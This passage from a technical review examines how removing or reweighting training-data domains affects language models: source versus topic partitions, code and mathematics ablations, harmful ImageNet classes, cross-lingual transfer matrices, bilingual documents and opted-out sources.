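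Even if mixing by topic had a large and reliable advantage over mixing by source, topics wouldn't be the truer units of attribution. In the medical and sports example, changing the weights of A and B achieves nothing because both contain the same mixture, while changing the weights of the topics can raise the score considerably. But the effect of losing A is still zero, and a developer negotiating with A needs to know that. Better mixing is evidence only that documents on the same topic affect these benchmarks more similarly than documents from the same source do, which makes topics more useful for explaining where an ability comes from.

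Measured topic effects also depend on how documents are labelled. When Peng and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label documents directly, its first choice matched the assigned topic for 57 per cent of them, and one of its first three choices matched for 81 per cent. Many of the mismatches are probably documents with more than one topic, but real labelling errors shrink the measured effects. If a classifier swaps a fifth of the medical text with a fifth of the sports text, the apparent effect of removing "medical" text shrinks from −8 to −4.8 points.

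### Smaller groups and copied text

Dividing groups further can separate effects that cancel. Splitting source A by topic replaces one effect of zero with effects of −4 and +4, both much easier to detect. But if all of a group's text acts alike, splitting it only makes the effects smaller. When k equal parts share an effect evenly, each part has 1/k of the effect and needs k² times as many runs to detect it. If five runs per arm are enough to measure the effect of a topic, measuring each of its 24 format subgroups would take 2,880 runs per arm.

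Testing more groups also produces more false positives. Testing all 576 pairs of topics and formats at 5 per cent significance would produce about 29 false positives if no pair had a real effect. Wettig and colleagues avoided fitting 576 weights by treating topics and formats as independent, but a mixture built this way can't reflect a benefit specific to one pair, such as academic writing about health. Findings can also change with the number of groups. In the LinMix experiments described earlier, assuming diminishing returns improved the chosen mixture with 24 topics but not with 288 smaller domains.

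Copied text affects some partitions more than others. Removing a newspaper's website leaves republished copies of its articles on other sites, but removing an article's topic removes every copy, because a topic classifier that uses only the text gives them all the same label. Copying alone can therefore make source effects look smaller than topic effects. Deleting duplicates first doesn't fully solve the problem for attribution, because the software keeps one copy, often chosen by file order, and the text's whole effect is then attributed to that copy's source.

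### Choosing a partition after seeing the results

An analyst can argue that publishers don't matter by reporting the two zeros from the medical and sports example, or that content matters by reporting −8 and +8, without falsifying anything. Suppliers can similarly split a source to gain credit.

Regrouping can also create effects out of noise. Suppose an analyst removes 100 small groups one at a time. None has a true effect, but each result has independent noise of 0.5 points. The 50 highest results add up to about +20 points, and the 50 lowest to about −20. The analyst can then invent a description for each half. New runs that leave out one half or the other would show no effect.

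Peng and colleagues' best result, a score of 45.23, also involves selection, though in a milder form. It came from giving more weight to science, relationships and health, the three topics with the highest averages in an earlier experiment on the same nine benchmarks, so part of the 1.74-point gain over natural proportions may be luck. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that they set the number of topics by human judgement rather than model performance. This is less of a concern, because the choice didn't depend on benchmark scores.

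The best protection is to choose a partition that matches the decision and fix it before measuring any effects. A study should report how it assigned documents to groups, how accurate the labels are, how many documents and tokens each group has, and how much text is duplicated between groups. It should also list every partition the researchers tried, including those that showed no effect. For source removals, a table of each source's topics and formats would reveal cases like A and B, where large opposing effects cancel to zero. Repeating the main removals under a second partition is a stronger check, and publishing each document's label lets other researchers run it.

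## Which domains support which capabilities

Removing a domain usually harms performance on the tasks that most resemble it. This is the most consistent finding from removal experiments. In *MixtureVitae* (2025), for example, a model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 0.47 to 0.03 when the researchers removed the instruction, reasoning and mathematics data, but only to 0.41 when they removed the web pages instead. Researchers agree less on the broader claims that varied web text supports almost every ability and that computer code improves reasoning in ordinary language. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the rules for replacing removed data, the benchmarks and the definitions of code.

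### Removing nine domains from the Pile

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, divided the Pile into nine domains and trained one model without each domain. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained for the same 88,064 steps, or about 185 billion tokens, so text from the remaining domains replaced the removed text. Longpre and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on question answering and tested it on 27 question-answering datasets. The table gives changes in F1, a score out of 100 for how well the words of an answer match the correct one.

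| Domain removed | Share of corpus | Average change | Change on the matching questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 27% | −4.8 | −6.2 (web) |
| Books | 7% | −2.7 | +1.0 (books) |
| OpenWebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 7% | −1.4 | −4.1 (web) |
| PubMed (biomedical papers) | 15% | −1.2 | −5.8 (biomedical) |
| Legal | 9% | −0.6 | – |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3 | −1.3 (Wikipedia) |
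| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1 | – |
| Academic papers | 13% | +0.2 | +2.2 (academic) |
| Social (chat logs, emails, subtitles) | 1% | +0.4 | – |

Size alone doesn't explain these effects, since code and mathematics made up almost a fifth of the corpus and removing them changed the average by only 0.1 points. Longpre and colleagues attribute the effects to the varied content of web pages and books. Their figures for books are uncertain, though, because the appendix lists books as 14 per cent of the Pile (118 of 825 gigabytes) and academic papers as 7 per cent, roughly the reverse of the shares in the table.

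PubMed is the clearest case of a domain that helps a model answer questions on the domain's subject. On academic questions, however, removing Common Crawl lowered the score by 5.9 points, while removing academic papers raised it. Longpre and colleagues suggest that web pages and books already cover the academic topics. The papers were also a poor match for the "academic" questions, because the papers come from sources such as arXiv and the questions largely from school science exams.

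Each condition was run only once, so many of the smaller effects are probably noise. All nine removals lowered the score on web questions, by between 2.5 and 6.3 points. Even removing the social text, about 1 per cent of the corpus, lowered it by 3.7. The most likely explanation is that the one model trained on everything did unusually well on these questions. Comparing each model with the median of the nine avoids relying on that baseline. Common Crawl still stands out in every category, but its effect on web questions shrinks from −6.2 to −2.5. The results therefore support the importance of web text much more strongly than they support Longpre and colleagues' advice to include as many sources as possible.

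This study seems to have controlled the amount of training, despite Petty and colleagues' objection that it didn't, since the published settings give the same number of steps for all models of this size. The removals did reduce the amount of distinct text.

### Leave-one-out runs since 2025

In *MobileLLM-R1*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025) also found that web text had the broadest effect. They used leave-one-out runs to help choose data for a family of reasoning models with 140 to 950 million parameters. The full mixture drew equally from seven datasets, so removing one raised the share of each of the others from about 14 to 17 per cent. No run repeated a document, and the smallest dataset, Wikipedia, has only 3.7 billion tokens, so an equal mixture of all seven could contain at most about 26 billion tokens.

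The researchers measured loss on three collections of text, covering code, mathematics and general knowledge. Removing FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages, raised the loss most on all three. Removing StarCoder, a code dataset, raised the loss on mathematics more than removing OpenWebMath, a mathematics dataset, raised the loss on code. Wikipedia helped with general knowledge but contributed little to code or mathematics.

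The test text probably favoured some of these results. Zhao, Chang and colleagues filtered the collections with FineWeb-Edu's own classifier, keeping only text with high educational value, so even the code and mathematics samples may resemble FineWeb-Edu. The mathematics collection also drew on Algebraic Stack, a dataset of mathematical code, which could explain why StarCoder helped. The code collection included samples from StarCoder itself, so part of StarCoder's effect there is close to self-loss.

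Equal sampling also gave FineWeb-Edu only a 14 per cent share of the data in the experiment, whereas it supplied 64 per cent of the tokens in the final models' first phase of pretraining. The leave-one-out runs measure its contribution at the smaller share, so they don't establish how much the final models would lose without it.

In *MixtureVitae*, by contrast, web pages mattered less than instruction data. That study trained one model on the full dataset, one without web pages and one without instruction data, each for 100 billion tokens. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because predicting text and solving problems are different measures. A model may need web text to predict a wide range of documents but worked examples to solve a school mathematics problem. *MixtureVitae* removed the mathematics and the instruction format together, so its results don't show which the model needed.

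Adding such data can also help at a larger scale. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) compared models pretrained on a trillion tokens with and without reasoning examples. A large, varied collection raised mathematics performance by 28.4 per cent and code performance by 9 per cent. A smaller, higher-quality collection helped less.

### Code and reasoning in ordinary language

In *To Code, or Not to Code*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained 64 models to find out how code in the training data affects other abilities. The experiment closest to removing code entirely used six models with 470 million parameters, each trained on 200 billion tokens. The share of code ranged from zero to 100 per cent, and the rest was ordinary text.

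With 25 per cent code in the training mixture, the score for reasoning in ordinary language was 3.4 per cent higher than with no code, and the score for world knowledge was 3.4 per cent lower. At 75 per cent code, reasoning held up but world knowledge was 31 per cent lower. The loss of knowledge is easy to explain, because code replaced text containing facts. The small gain in reasoning could be noise, because each mixture had only one run.

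The study's larger gains depend on the order of the data. A model trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then 200 billion of text that included 10 per cent code scored 8.8 per cent higher on reasoning than a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text alone. A model trained throughout on equal parts code and text scored only 3.2 per cent higher than the text-only model, although it trained on nearly as much code. (Elsewhere the paper puts the gap between the two models trained with code at 2.9 per cent, which would imply a gain of about 5.7 per cent for the second.) A model trained on text in two stages would help show how much of the benefit came from the code and how much from restarting training.

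Removing code lowered world knowledge in the cooldown but raised it in models trained from scratch. Aryabumi and colleagues took a model that had trained on a balanced mixture and then on text, and trained it on 40 billion more tokens of high-quality data, either with 20 per cent code or with none. The score for world knowledge rose by 10.1 per cent with code and by 3.1 per cent without it. Reasoning improved by 3.6 per cent with code and did not improve without it. By the cooldown, a model has already trained on a great deal of text, so it may lose less when code replaces some of the remaining text.

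### Pure code and mixed code

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, reached a different conclusion with a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens. They removed only "pure" code, meaning programs without explanations or comments, and kept a separate domain called Code-NL, which mixes code with ordinary language, as in a worked problem in finance or physics. To keep the total number of training tokens fixed, they scaled up the other domains in proportion.

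Their main models were mixtures of experts. The model with pure code was much better at programming, but its average score on mathematics benchmarks was 14.4 per cent lower than that of the model without pure code. It also scored 2.4 per cent lower on HellaSwag and 2.1 per cent lower on PIQA, another test of commonsense reasoning.

In a second experiment, Zhao, Fang and colleagues kept the amount of mathematics fixed but replaced some of it with more structured examples, such as solutions with explicit steps. The table gives percentage changes in score from including pure code and from using the structured examples.

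| Benchmark | Including pure code | Using structured mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | +0.4% | −6.3% |
| CMath (relatively simple problems) | −3.0% | −2.0% |
| MathBench | −10.2% | +14.5% |
| College Math | −12.5% | +30.1% |
| MATH (harder problems) | −22.6% | +23.2% |
| OlympiadBench (competition problems) | −47.2% | +47.8% |

Neither change helped much with simple problems, but both had large relative effects on hard ones. Relative figures can exaggerate these effects, since a drop from 4 correct answers to 2 is a 50 per cent drop. The structured examples were also about five times as long as the ordinary mathematics examples, so some of their benefit may come from length or detail.

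Zhao, Fang and colleagues argue that earlier studies found benefits from code partly because they counted mixed material as code. Aryabumi and colleagues, for example, counted markup languages such as HTML and Markdown, whose files often contain ordinary writing. Their results fit this explanation. When they replaced 15 per cent of a code-only training set with notebooks, GitHub issues and programming questions and answers, reasoning improved by 6.3 per cent, but programming performance fell.

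The explanation is plausible. Removing Code-NL would test it directly, but the study removed only pure code and mathematics. Redundancy could also explain the disagreement. After Zhao, Fang and colleagues removed pure code, their corpus still contained mathematics and Code-NL, so the model had other examples of structured reasoning. Aryabumi and colleagues' text-only corpus had far fewer, because they had excluded StackExchange as well as GitHub.

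The effect of mathematics data on programming also depends on the benchmark. On CodeForces, a test of competitive programming, the full model scored 37.1 per cent higher than the model without mathematics data, but on CruxEval, which tests reasoning about what code does, it scored 17.3 per cent lower.

Broader comparisons don't settle how removing code affects a model. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) pools results from existing models and estimates that 15 to 25 per cent code is best for tasks in ordinary language, but those models also differ in many other ways that may affect the estimate. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares mixtures with 25, 35 and 45 per cent code. Scores on science questions and social reasoning rose with the share of code, while scores on physical reasoning fell. Every mixture contained code, so the comparison doesn't test its removal.

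*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tries to separate the content of code from its form by building matching instruction datasets in ordinary language and in code, then fine-tuning models on each. This could show which properties of code help reasoning, but fine-tuning can't establish what a model would have learned without code in pretraining.

### Removing harmful image classes

The clearest evidence that removing data can help comes from image recognition. In *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied transfer learning, in which developers train a model on one large dataset and then adapt it to another task. Their large dataset was ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, such as ostriches and fire engines.

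The researchers expected removing a single class to have little effect, partly because ImageNet has many similar classes, including more than 100 dog breeds. They therefore trained 7,540 copies of ResNet-18, a small network, each on a random half of the classes. To estimate a class's influence on a target task, they compared the average results of networks trained with and without it. Like the Banzhaf value, this method averages over many combinations of groups.

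They then tested the estimates by removing the classes with the most negative influence. The table gives accuracy on five of the 11 target tasks, averaged over ten runs. The last column is for networks trained only on ImageNet classes related to the target task.

| Target task | All of ImageNet | Without harmful classes | Related classes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 81.2% | 83.6% | 75.5% |
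| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 59.4% | 61.5% | 55.2% |
| Pets | 83.4% | 87.6% | 87.2% |
| Cars | 39.6% | 40.6% | 21.7% |
| Flowers | 82.9% | 82.9% | – |

Accuracy rose on ten of the 11 tasks. The larger gains, such as those on CIFAR-10 and Pets, far exceed the variation between runs. Jain and colleagues reported the best result after trying different numbers of removed classes, so some of the smaller gains may be luck. Every network was trained for 16 passes over its data, so removing classes also shortened training, and the gains can't come from extra training on the remaining classes.

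A class can do harm. For example, the adapted model often mistook one image of a dog in CIFAR-10 for a horse, but did so less often when the researchers removed the "sorrel horse" class from ImageNet. However, the estimates didn't reliably predict such effects for individual images. Among 112 images they identified as strongly affected by one of 14 classes, removing the class improved the results for 53 per cent and worsened them for 34 per cent.

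Adaptation also did little to correct what these networks had learned from a harmful class, because it changed only their last layer. Even so, the last column is evidence against keeping only data that resembles the task. Limiting ImageNet to related classes improved accuracy on pets but almost halved it on cars.

### Testing datasets one at a time

A more common design in reports on open models is to train a separate model on each candidate dataset. In *Tucano 2 Cool*, Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026) used such data ablations while developing Portuguese language models with 0.5 to 3.7 billion parameters. This design can help developers rank datasets, but it tests whether each dataset is sufficient on its own, not whether removing it from the full mixture would make the model worse. Two redundant datasets might both rank highly, and a specialist dataset that is essential in a mixture might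 rank poorly because a model can't learn general language from it alone.

*Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) gives a controlled example of two sources that work best together. The task was to follow a chain of relationships between people and name the last person. One source stated individual relationships, and the other gave examples of following a chain. When questions required relationships missing from the chain examples, models trained on mixtures of both sources did better than models trained on either alone, so testing one dataset at a time would undervalue both.

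In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers test a new source for midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning, by training a small model on half new data and half an existing mixture. This can reveal harmful interactions with the existing data, and the developers also use sudden jumps in loss to find bad documents. But the test measures the effect of adding a source at a 50 per cent share. Removing a source that makes up only 2 per cent of the final mixture may have a much smaller effect, or even the opposite one.

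### Specialization, breadth and scale

The link between a domain and similar tasks also appears after pretraining. *SCOPE* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on four kinds of open-ended task, then repeated the training, leaving out one kind each time. Removing writing tasks lowered the score on Arena-Hard, a test based on user requests, by 8.1 points. Removing planning tasks mainly affected structured reasoning. For example, the score on a test of research planning fell by 2.9 points.

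Some abilities have no obvious matching domain. In the experiment on injected thoughts, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that OLMo-3.1-32B named the injected concept in 7.0 per cent of trials after training on all eight domains, and in 5.4 to 7.0 per cent when one domain was left out. Each figure has an error of about one percentage point, so no removal had a clear effect.

Varied data can matter even within a domain. *More with Less* (2026) reduced the number of data sources for certain tasks while training a two-billion-parameter model on satellite and aerial images. Nine of the 11 scores on those tasks fell, and the average change was −2.6 points. Scores on other tasks rose by an average of 1.0 point. Because the number of training examples and steps stayed fixed, this is better evidence for variety than the Pile removals.

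The improvement on other tasks resembles the improvement in mathematics that Zhao, Fang and colleagues found when they removed pure code. Both experiments kept the training budget fixed, so a developer who loses a source and can't replace it might not see the same gains. Jain and colleagues' results are stronger evidence that some data is harmful, because accuracy improved even though training was shorter.

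How removal effects change with scale is less clear. Aryabumi and colleagues found similar trends in models with 470 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and VentureBeat quotes them as expecting the findings to hold for larger models. Zhao, Fang and colleagues saw the same general pattern in dense models with one and five billion parameters and in mixture-of-experts models with different numbers of experts. But *The Magic Correlations* warns that conclusions about data mixtures from small experiments may not carry over to larger models.

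The measured importance of a kind of task also depends on how long the model trains. In *SCOPE*, the full mixture led the best version with one kind of task removed by 0.24 points after the first round of training, 0.99 after the second, and 1.55 after the third. A short trial would have understated how much all four kinds of task mattered by the end.

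## Removing languages from multilingual training

A language is also a domain, and removing all the text in one language hurts the model's performance most in that language. It can also change performance in other languages, an effect called cross-lingual transfer. If S is all the Spanish text in a corpus and f is the loss on Portuguese, the leave-group-out effect measures how much the Spanish text (the added language) contributes to the model's performance in Portuguese (the target language).

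Training on Spanish may help a model with Portuguese because the two languages share an alphabet, many words and much of their grammar. It may also hurt, because Spanish text uses training tokens that could have gone to Portuguese, and the model has to fit both languages into a fixed number of parameters.

### Transfer or competition

The rule for replacing removed data determines how well an experiment separates transfer from this competition. Suppose a corpus is half Spanish and half Portuguese, and a developer removes the Spanish.

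If Spanish is removed and nothing replaces it, the run is shorter but the amount of Portuguese stays the same. Competition for tokens then doesn't affect the result, which still combines transfer with competition for parameters. If more Portuguese replaces the Spanish, the loss on Portuguese will nearly always fall. If Japanese replaces it, the result shows how much more Spanish helps Portuguese than an unrelated language does. Repeating the comparison with a larger model helps to isolate competition for parameters, because harm from a lack of capacity should shrink as the model grows.

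Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, applied two of these rules to English. They trained models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on web text in 30 languages. In one setting, they fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, so more English meant less text in the other languages. The average loss on those languages stayed fairly steady up to about 40 per cent English and then rose. In the other setting, they kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English to them. The loss on those languages hardly changed, even when English made up 60 per cent of the mixture.

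The effect of removing English from a mixture that is 60 per cent English therefore depends on what happens to its token budget. The other languages improve if they take over that budget and stay about the same if the run shrinks instead. In the first setting, English hurt the other languages only because it left less of the budget for their text. The second setting shows little transfer from English, at least on average and for languages that already had 90 billion tokens between them.

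### How to build a transfer matrix

*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) presents a transfer matrix for 38 languages, a table of scores for how much each language helps or harms each of the others. The project included 774 training runs on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. The text came from MADLAD-400, a web corpus covering more than 400 languages, and the researchers tested performance in 48 languages.

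Each directly measured score compares two models with two billion parameters. The first trains on 42 billion tokens of the target language. The second trains on equal amounts of the target language and the added language until it reaches the first model's loss on the target language. The score is

2 − (tokens the second model needs / 42 billion).

| Score | Total tokens needed (billion) | Of which target language |
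|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 31.5 |
| 0 | 84 | 42 |
| −0.5 | 105 | 52.5 |

A score of 1 means that a token of the added language helps as much as a token of the target language. A score of 0 means that the added language makes no difference, because the second model needs as much target text as the first.

For scores between 0 and 1, the replacement rule determines whether removing a language raises or lowers the loss. Suppose Spanish scores 0.5 for Portuguese, so that 31.5 billion tokens of each language do as well as 42 billion tokens of Portuguese alone. If the developer removes the Spanish and shrinks the run, the model trains on only 31.5 billion tokens of Portuguese and the loss rises. If the developer replaces the Spanish with more Portuguese, the model trains on 63 billion tokens of Portuguese and the loss falls.

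Measuring every pair of 38 languages would take 703 bilingual training runs. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues ran the 45 pairs of ten languages, which gives 90 scores, one for each direction in each pair (the paper elsewhere gives the number as 80). To predict the rest with less compute, they took a model trained on a trillion tokens in about 420 languages, trained it further on one language at a time, and recorded how its loss in the other languages changed. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to convert these changes into transfer scores.

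The predictions had an R² of 0.85 on measured pairs left out of the fitting. But all of those pairs came from the same ten languages, each with a good deal of text, so the test is much weaker evidence that the predictions are accurate for languages such as Urdu and Pashto, whose scores are all predicted.

### Which languages help which

The strongest scores were mostly between closely related languages: Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese; Swedish and Norwegian; Indonesian and Malay. Urdu and Pashto had strongly negative scores with every other language. English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of 30 targets, French for 16, Spanish for 13 and Hebrew for 11. In a post also called *ATLAS*, Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026) suggest that English, French and Spanish help so widely because the web has so much varied, good text in them. It is harder to explain why Hebrew helps so many languages,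 since few share its script, and its scores are also predictions.

Pairs that share a script had an average score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs that don't. If these averages are on the scale of the formula above, the bilingual models needed about 47 and 50 billion tokens of the target language, respectively, instead of 42 billion. A shared script therefore reduced the average harm from adding a language but didn't eliminate it. Competition for parameters can probably explain this harm, since larger models had better scores, including for pairs that interfered with each other, such as English and Chinese. Competition for tokens can't explain it, because the score already allows for the tokens spent on the added language.

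Transfer from one language to another is a poor guide to transfer in the opposite direction, with a correlation of −0.11 across all pairs. French and Spanish had similar scores in both directions, as did Russian and Ukrainian, but scores differed widely by direction for Chinese and Farsi and for Russian and Vietnamese. Mozilla Data Collective's *ATLAS Cross-Lingual Transfer Matrix* (2026) publishes the scores in a table with target languages in rows and added languages in columns, so a developer who reads down a column instead of along a row could easily pick the wrong languages.

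Each of these scores describes a mixture of just two languages in equal amounts, so it doesn't estimate what a multilingual model would lose without a language. Spanish might help Catalan a great deal when the model trains on only those two languages, but removing Spanish from a corpus that also contains Portuguese, Italian and French might change little.

For larger mixtures, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues predict the loss from a count of "effective" tokens. Leaving out an adjustment for repeated text, the count is

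target tokens + Σ τᵢ × (tokens of language i) + τ_other × (all remaining tokens).

If τ is 0.3 for Spanish, ten Spanish tokens are worth three Portuguese ones. Removing Spanish and shrinking the run subtracts its term from the count, while replacing it with Portuguese raises the count whenever τ is below 1. On held-out mixtures, R² was 0.82 with a separate τ for each of three languages and 0.66 with a single τ for all the added languages, so knowing which languages are in the mixture improves the prediction considerably. But the formula only adds the terms together, so it can't represent Spanish being worth less to Catalan because Portuguese already provides the same benefit.

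### English against a close relative

Foroutan and colleagues tested the common belief that related languages help most. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on mixtures in which a pivot language made up a large share. A pivot is a language with plenty of text that is supposed to help the smaller ones, and here it was English, Russian or an equal mixture of both. The smaller languages were a Slavic group, including Ukrainian, Polish and Czech, and an overlapping group written in Cyrillic, including Kazakh and Tajik.

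English and Russian did about equally well when the pivot took up to half of the training data. Russian did slightly better once the pivot reached about 60 per cent, which left little text in the smaller languages. The mixture of the two gave the lowest loss overall. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that they complement each other because English offers broader coverage and Russian more closely resembles the smaller languages.

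This is good evidence against always choosing a pivot from the same family, but it doesn't show that relatedness is unimportant. English web text may be better or more varied than Russian web text, which could offset the greater distance between the languages. The experiment also covers only one family, and its "Slavic" group includes Mongolian, which isn't a Slavic language. The results are compatible with *ATLAS*, where English was the most common helper but close relatives still had the best scores.

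Relatedness seems to matter most when the target language has very little text. Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, trained more than 10,000 small models on 252 languages. They kept the target text fixed and added text from ten other languages, which were either the most or the least similar to the target. For languages with only a million tokens, similar languages helped as much as 33 per cent more target text would have, and dissimilar ones as much as 22 per cent more. (These figures are for the largest models and the most helpful amount of added text.)

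The two studies' findings differ on which kind of similarity between languages matters. Chang and colleagues found that similarity in grammar explained 24.2 per cent of the variation in performance, and that adding geography and shared vocabulary raised this to only 26.4 per cent. In *ATLAS*, a shared script had a larger effect than a shared family. This may be partly because Chang and colleagues gave each target language its own token vocabulary, while *ATLAS* used one for all languages, so languages with the same script could share more tokens.

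### The curse of multilinguality

Adding languages can make a model worse at each of them, which researchers call the curse of multilinguality. Chang and colleagues found that, for languages with a billion tokens of text, adding another billion tokens from other languages did as much harm as removing 63 per cent of the target language's text. In their smallest models, with about nine million parameters, the figure was 88 per cent. Adding similar languages did slightly more harm than adding dissimilar ones.

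The target-language text stayed the same, so a lack of it didn't make the models worse. The decline was smaller in larger models, which suggests that limited capacity caused it. But even the largest of these models had only about 45 million parameters, so the figures probably overstate the harm to a modern model.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues measured the effect with much larger models, using mixtures of 4 to 50 languages in equal amounts. They fitted the formula

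loss = c + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^−0.04 / D^β,

where K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens per language. The positive exponent means that more languages need more parameters. The negative one means that each language needs slightly less text of its own, because the others help.

According to Longpre and Ebrahimi, doubling the number of languages without raising the loss takes 1.18 times as many parameters and 1.66 times as many tokens in total, or 83 per cent as many per language. Applied in reverse, the formula predicts that a developer who drops half the languages could reach the same loss with 15 per cent fewer parameters and 40 per cent fewer tokens, though each remaining language would need about 20 per cent more text. The formula includes the number of languages but not which languages they are, so it predicts the same effect on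 Portuguese from dropping Spanish as from dropping Japanese.

Foroutan and colleagues found little sign of the curse of multilinguality when they raised the number of training languages from 25 to 400. They trained three-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, 40 per cent of which were always English.

| Languages | English loss, natural proportions | English loss, small languages given more weight |
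|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 |

Giving more weight to small languages also raised the loss on the other languages by up to about 0.1. The rise was smaller when the original languages kept the same amount of text, so part of it came from competition for tokens. Foroutan and colleagues blame much of the remaining rise on poor-quality text in very small languages.

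The 25 most common languages supply most of the text on the web, so the other 375 probably made up a small part of the mixture in natural proportions. The stable results there suggest that a developer can add a small amount of text in hundreds of languages without harming English, but the model may not learn those languages well.

### Documents in two languages

All these experiments assume that a language can be cleanly separated from the rest of the corpus. Developers usually sort text by giving each document one language label, which leaves in foreign quotations, bilingual pages and mislabelled documents, a problem called language contamination. A trillion-token corpus that is 99.9 per cent English still contains a billion tokens in other languages, as many as Chang and colleagues used for each of their best-supplied languages. A model trained on such "English-only" text may have learned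 some French from the French text left in it, which an experimenter could mistake for transfer from English.

Some of this text puts two languages side by side in one document. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) studied how such "incidental bilingualism" contributed to the translation ability of PaLM, a Google language model. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) cite that study in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, for which they removed bilingual documents and trained models from scratch.

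They paired English with German, Spanish or French, using 60 billion tokens of each language. First, a language detector scored every sentence, and they kept the roughly 5 per cent of documents that seemed to mix languages. A large language model then checked these candidates and confirmed about 2 per cent of the corpus as bilingual. It sorted the confirmed documents into three kinds:

- Parallel documents (14 per cent) give the same content in both languages, such as a rental listing with its translation or a thesis with two abstracts.
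- Code-switching documents (72 per cent) move between languages without translating, as in a forum discussion or an English article with a French quotation.
- Miscellaneous documents (14 per cent) combine unrelated text, such as an English article with a French software notice.

For each pair of languages, they trained four models with 1.35 billion parameters for the same number of steps. The table gives average results. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation, from 0 to 100. XQuAD and MLQA are sets of questions about passages of text. Their scores are the percentage of answers that are exactly correct, and cover only German and Spanish.

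| Training data | Translation (BLEU) | XQuAD | MLQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 22.3 | 30.4 | 21.7 |
| Without bilingual documents | 9.8 | 27.5 | 23.2 |
| Only parallel documents put back | 20.2 | 31.7 | 22.1 |
| Only code-switching documents put back | 12.4 | 29.5 | 19.7 |

Removing the bilingual documents cut the translation score by more than half, and putting back the parallel ones restored most of it. Those documents make up only about 0.3 per cent of the corpus. The drop is far too large to be noise, and it appeared in all six translation directions. To translate well, a model of this size therefore needs text that connects the two languages as well as text in each.

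In the table, removing parallel documents from the full corpus lowers the score by 9.9 points, and removing code-switching documents lowers it by 2.1. Removing both lowers it by 12.5 points, close to the sum of 12.0, so neither kind did much to make up for the loss of the other.

Shao and colleagues examined 1,000 English-to-German translations to see what had gone wrong. The model trained without bilingual documents answered in German only 43.6 per cent of the time, compared with 86.6 per cent for the model trained on the full corpus. Most of its other answers were in English. Even when it answered in German, it had a BLEU score of 7.7, compared with 17.4 for the full-corpus model. It often kept the main point but lost details, such as the word "immediately".

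The model's internal representations help explain why. In a middle layer, the model trained without bilingual documents matched sentences to their translations almost as well as the full model (92.5 per cent against 93.7), but it was worse at matching single words (55.1 per cent against 68.7). Knowing roughly what a foreign sentence means may be enough to answer a question about it, but translating it requires the right words.

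The evidence on question answering is much weaker. After the removal, XQuAD scores fell by 2.9 points, from 30.4 to 27.5, with drops in both German and Spanish. Shao and colleagues note that the gap lasted throughout training, but they trained each model only once. MLQA scores rose by 1.5 points, and the four MLQA averages differ by as much as 3.5 points with no sensible pattern. If those differences are noise, the fall on XQuAD could be too.

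The difference could still be real, because in the version of XQuAD that Shao and colleagues used, the model reads a passage in one language and has to answer in the other, which is close to translation. In MLQA, the answer is in the same language as the passage, so the model can copy it. Scores on tests of reasoning and general understanding mostly changed little, and not in a consistent direction.

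### Dropping or adding a language

When a developer drops a language to make room for others, most of the benefit probably comes from the extra text in those others. If the remaining languages already have enough text, the results for English suggest that dropping a language will help them little. The languages most at risk are small ones closely related to a removed language. An average over all languages can hide that damage, so these small languages are worth testing separately.

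Removing a language such as French requires a separate decision about bilingual documents. Deleting every page that contains any French would also delete the parallel pages that help the model translate, while deleting only pages labelled French would leave some of them. Parallel documents make up so little of the training data that a developer who cares about translation has good reason to keep them. Tests of loss or reasoning alone might not show that removing them had hurt translation.

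The safest way to add a language is to keep the existing training text, add the new text to it, and make the model somewhat larger. Repeating or heavily weighting a small, noisy collection is riskier, as the results with 400 languages show. The transfer matrix can help in choosing which other languages to include, but its scores come from equal mixtures of two languages. A more direct test is to train a small model with and without the new language, at the share it would actually have.

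A developer who cares about only one language may do better to drop the others if that language has enough text. For models with two billion parameters, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues found that training from scratch on one language eventually beat further training of a multilingual model on that language, but only after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Few languages have that much text. In MADLAD-400, Hindi has 7.9 billion tokens and Swahili 770 million, so a developer working on either would do better to start from a multilingual model.

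## The cost of excluding opted-out and unlicensed sources

Publishers, courts and lawmakers can stop developers from using some sources, and how much this harms the model depends on what they exclude. A website can block crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training, by naming them in a file called robots.txt. A ban on training with copyrighted works would exclude much more, because copyright automatically covers nearly all recent writing, including blog posts whose writers have not objected to this use. A rule that allows only openly licensed text is a little looser, since it also admits copyrighted works whose owners let anyone use, change and share them. A single rightholder can also withdraw its own works.

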